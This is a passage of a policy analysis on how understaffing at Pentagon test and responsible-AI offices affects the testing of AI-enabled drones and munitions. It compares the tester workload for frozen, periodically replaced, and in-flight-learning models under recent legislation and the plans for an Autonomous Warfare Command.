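In October 2026 GAO found that the AI office's Responsible AI Division had filled only 3 of its 10 authorised posts as of February (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). The department had not completed 29 of the 64 efforts in its 2022 plan for responsible AI, and its responsible AI council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told GAO that other priorities, such as guidance on generative AI, had interfered. GAO recommended that the department address the staffing and give the council a formal charter. The division doesn't decide whether a munition passes its trials, so its vacancies matter less for weapons testing than the cuts to the test office do. But small programmes without AI specialists need the common guidance such a division could provide.

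The department is also buying many more drones. In July 2025 Hegseth ordered the services to treat small drones as consumables, more like ammunition than aircraft. On September 30, 2026, he announced Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. The team building it aims to nominate a commander by January 7, 2027, and to reach initial capability by October 1. The command's mission statement, quoted by Vincent, mentions rapid building, adaptation and "winning the cost exchange" but not testing, though the omission may mean little in a single sentence. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reports that Senator Gallego asked in June whether the existing Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff dedicated to limiting civilian harm during development and testing, a question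 that will apply to the new command on a larger scale.

### New test methods, ranges and records

The Pentagon should gain some new testing capacity, but much of it may arrive after the weapons do. The fiscal 2026 act requires a standard framework for assessing the department's AI models by June 1, 2027, four months before Autonomous Warfare Command's target date. The department then has until January 1, 2028, to assess its major AI systems, which the act defines as those with at least 500 users a year in the department. That definition fits a chatbot better than a munition. It is unclear whether a munition's user is the soldier who launches it or the unit that stores it, or whether it has any users. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some very powerful systems may have few users.

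The standard test methods that NSPM-11 ordered were due sooner, but there was no public sign of them by early December 2026. The same fiscal 2026 act requires the department to notify Congress within 30 days when it waives Directive 3000.09. Lawmakers will learn which weapons skipped the senior reviews, though the requirement won't add any tests.

The December 8 bill includes sections on regional test hubs, test corridors for small drones and an alternative test pathway for certain programmes. More places to fly would help the makers of the example munition, who need footage from more than one exercise area. But footage from a corridor cleared of people and traffic won't include the tractors and buses that the model must learn not to attack.

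The Senate committee's proposed incident repository could save testers much work, because every programme could use one entry about a confusing farm trailer to decide what to test. It was still only a proposal in early December. None of the section headings on research and testing in the House's December bill mentions it, though it could be elsewhere in the bill. The bill's "test and evaluation repository" appears to be something else, since the House Armed Services Committee had earlier used that name for a proposed register of test facilities.

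A repository also depends on people reporting what they see. The U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), a separate bill, would let operators report doubts about a weapon's reliability without fear of reprisal. It would also require the head of the operational test office to certify autonomous weapons that can choose and attack targets without human supervision. That would give an important decision to an independent tester, but it would add work to an office that already has too few people.

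### Which approach needs testers most

Test staff have the most work when frozen models are replaced frequently. Suppose 20 of the 173 programmes on the office's list each carry a frozen model that engineers replace every 24 days, producing about 300 new versions a year. If someone in the office spends five working days reviewing the test results for each version, the reviews take 1,500 days a year, or about seven people working full time. The warfare and cyber units had 37 civilian posts in January 2026, so the reviews would occupy nearly a fifth of them. Certifying the same 20 models once, at 60 days each, would take 1,200 days, compared with 1,500 every year for the frequent replacements.

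The office could review only the larger changes. If it reviewed one version in ten, its work would fall to 150 days a year. But someone in each programme would have to recognise which changes are large. The services would also need enough testers to examine the other nine in ten, and Warren and Norcross's letter refers to the services reducing their own test capabilities.

Certifying a model once is easier to plan for than retesting it as it adapts, because an army short of testers can postpone the trials. But commanders may not wait, and a few trials could become the only evidence for a model that stays in service for years. Forbidding learning after deployment adds little work, since inspectors can compare a returned munition's parameters with the approved ones. However, a ban doesn't show that the approved model works well.

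Testing weapons that learn in flight would require people who can test the learning process itself. They are scarcer than people who can test a fixed model, and the test office has lost its directorate for emerging technologies. Learning in flight might still appeal to an understaffed department, because nobody can test each new version anyway.

A shortage of testers probably harms frequent replacement most. Retraining can continue without them, so crews receive new versions on schedule with less and less evidence that each one works. Releasing fewer versions and testing each one fully is safer, but average effectiveness falls. For a model with a mean life of 8 weeks, it drops from about 81 percent with an update every 24 days to about 49 percent with one every 13 weeks.
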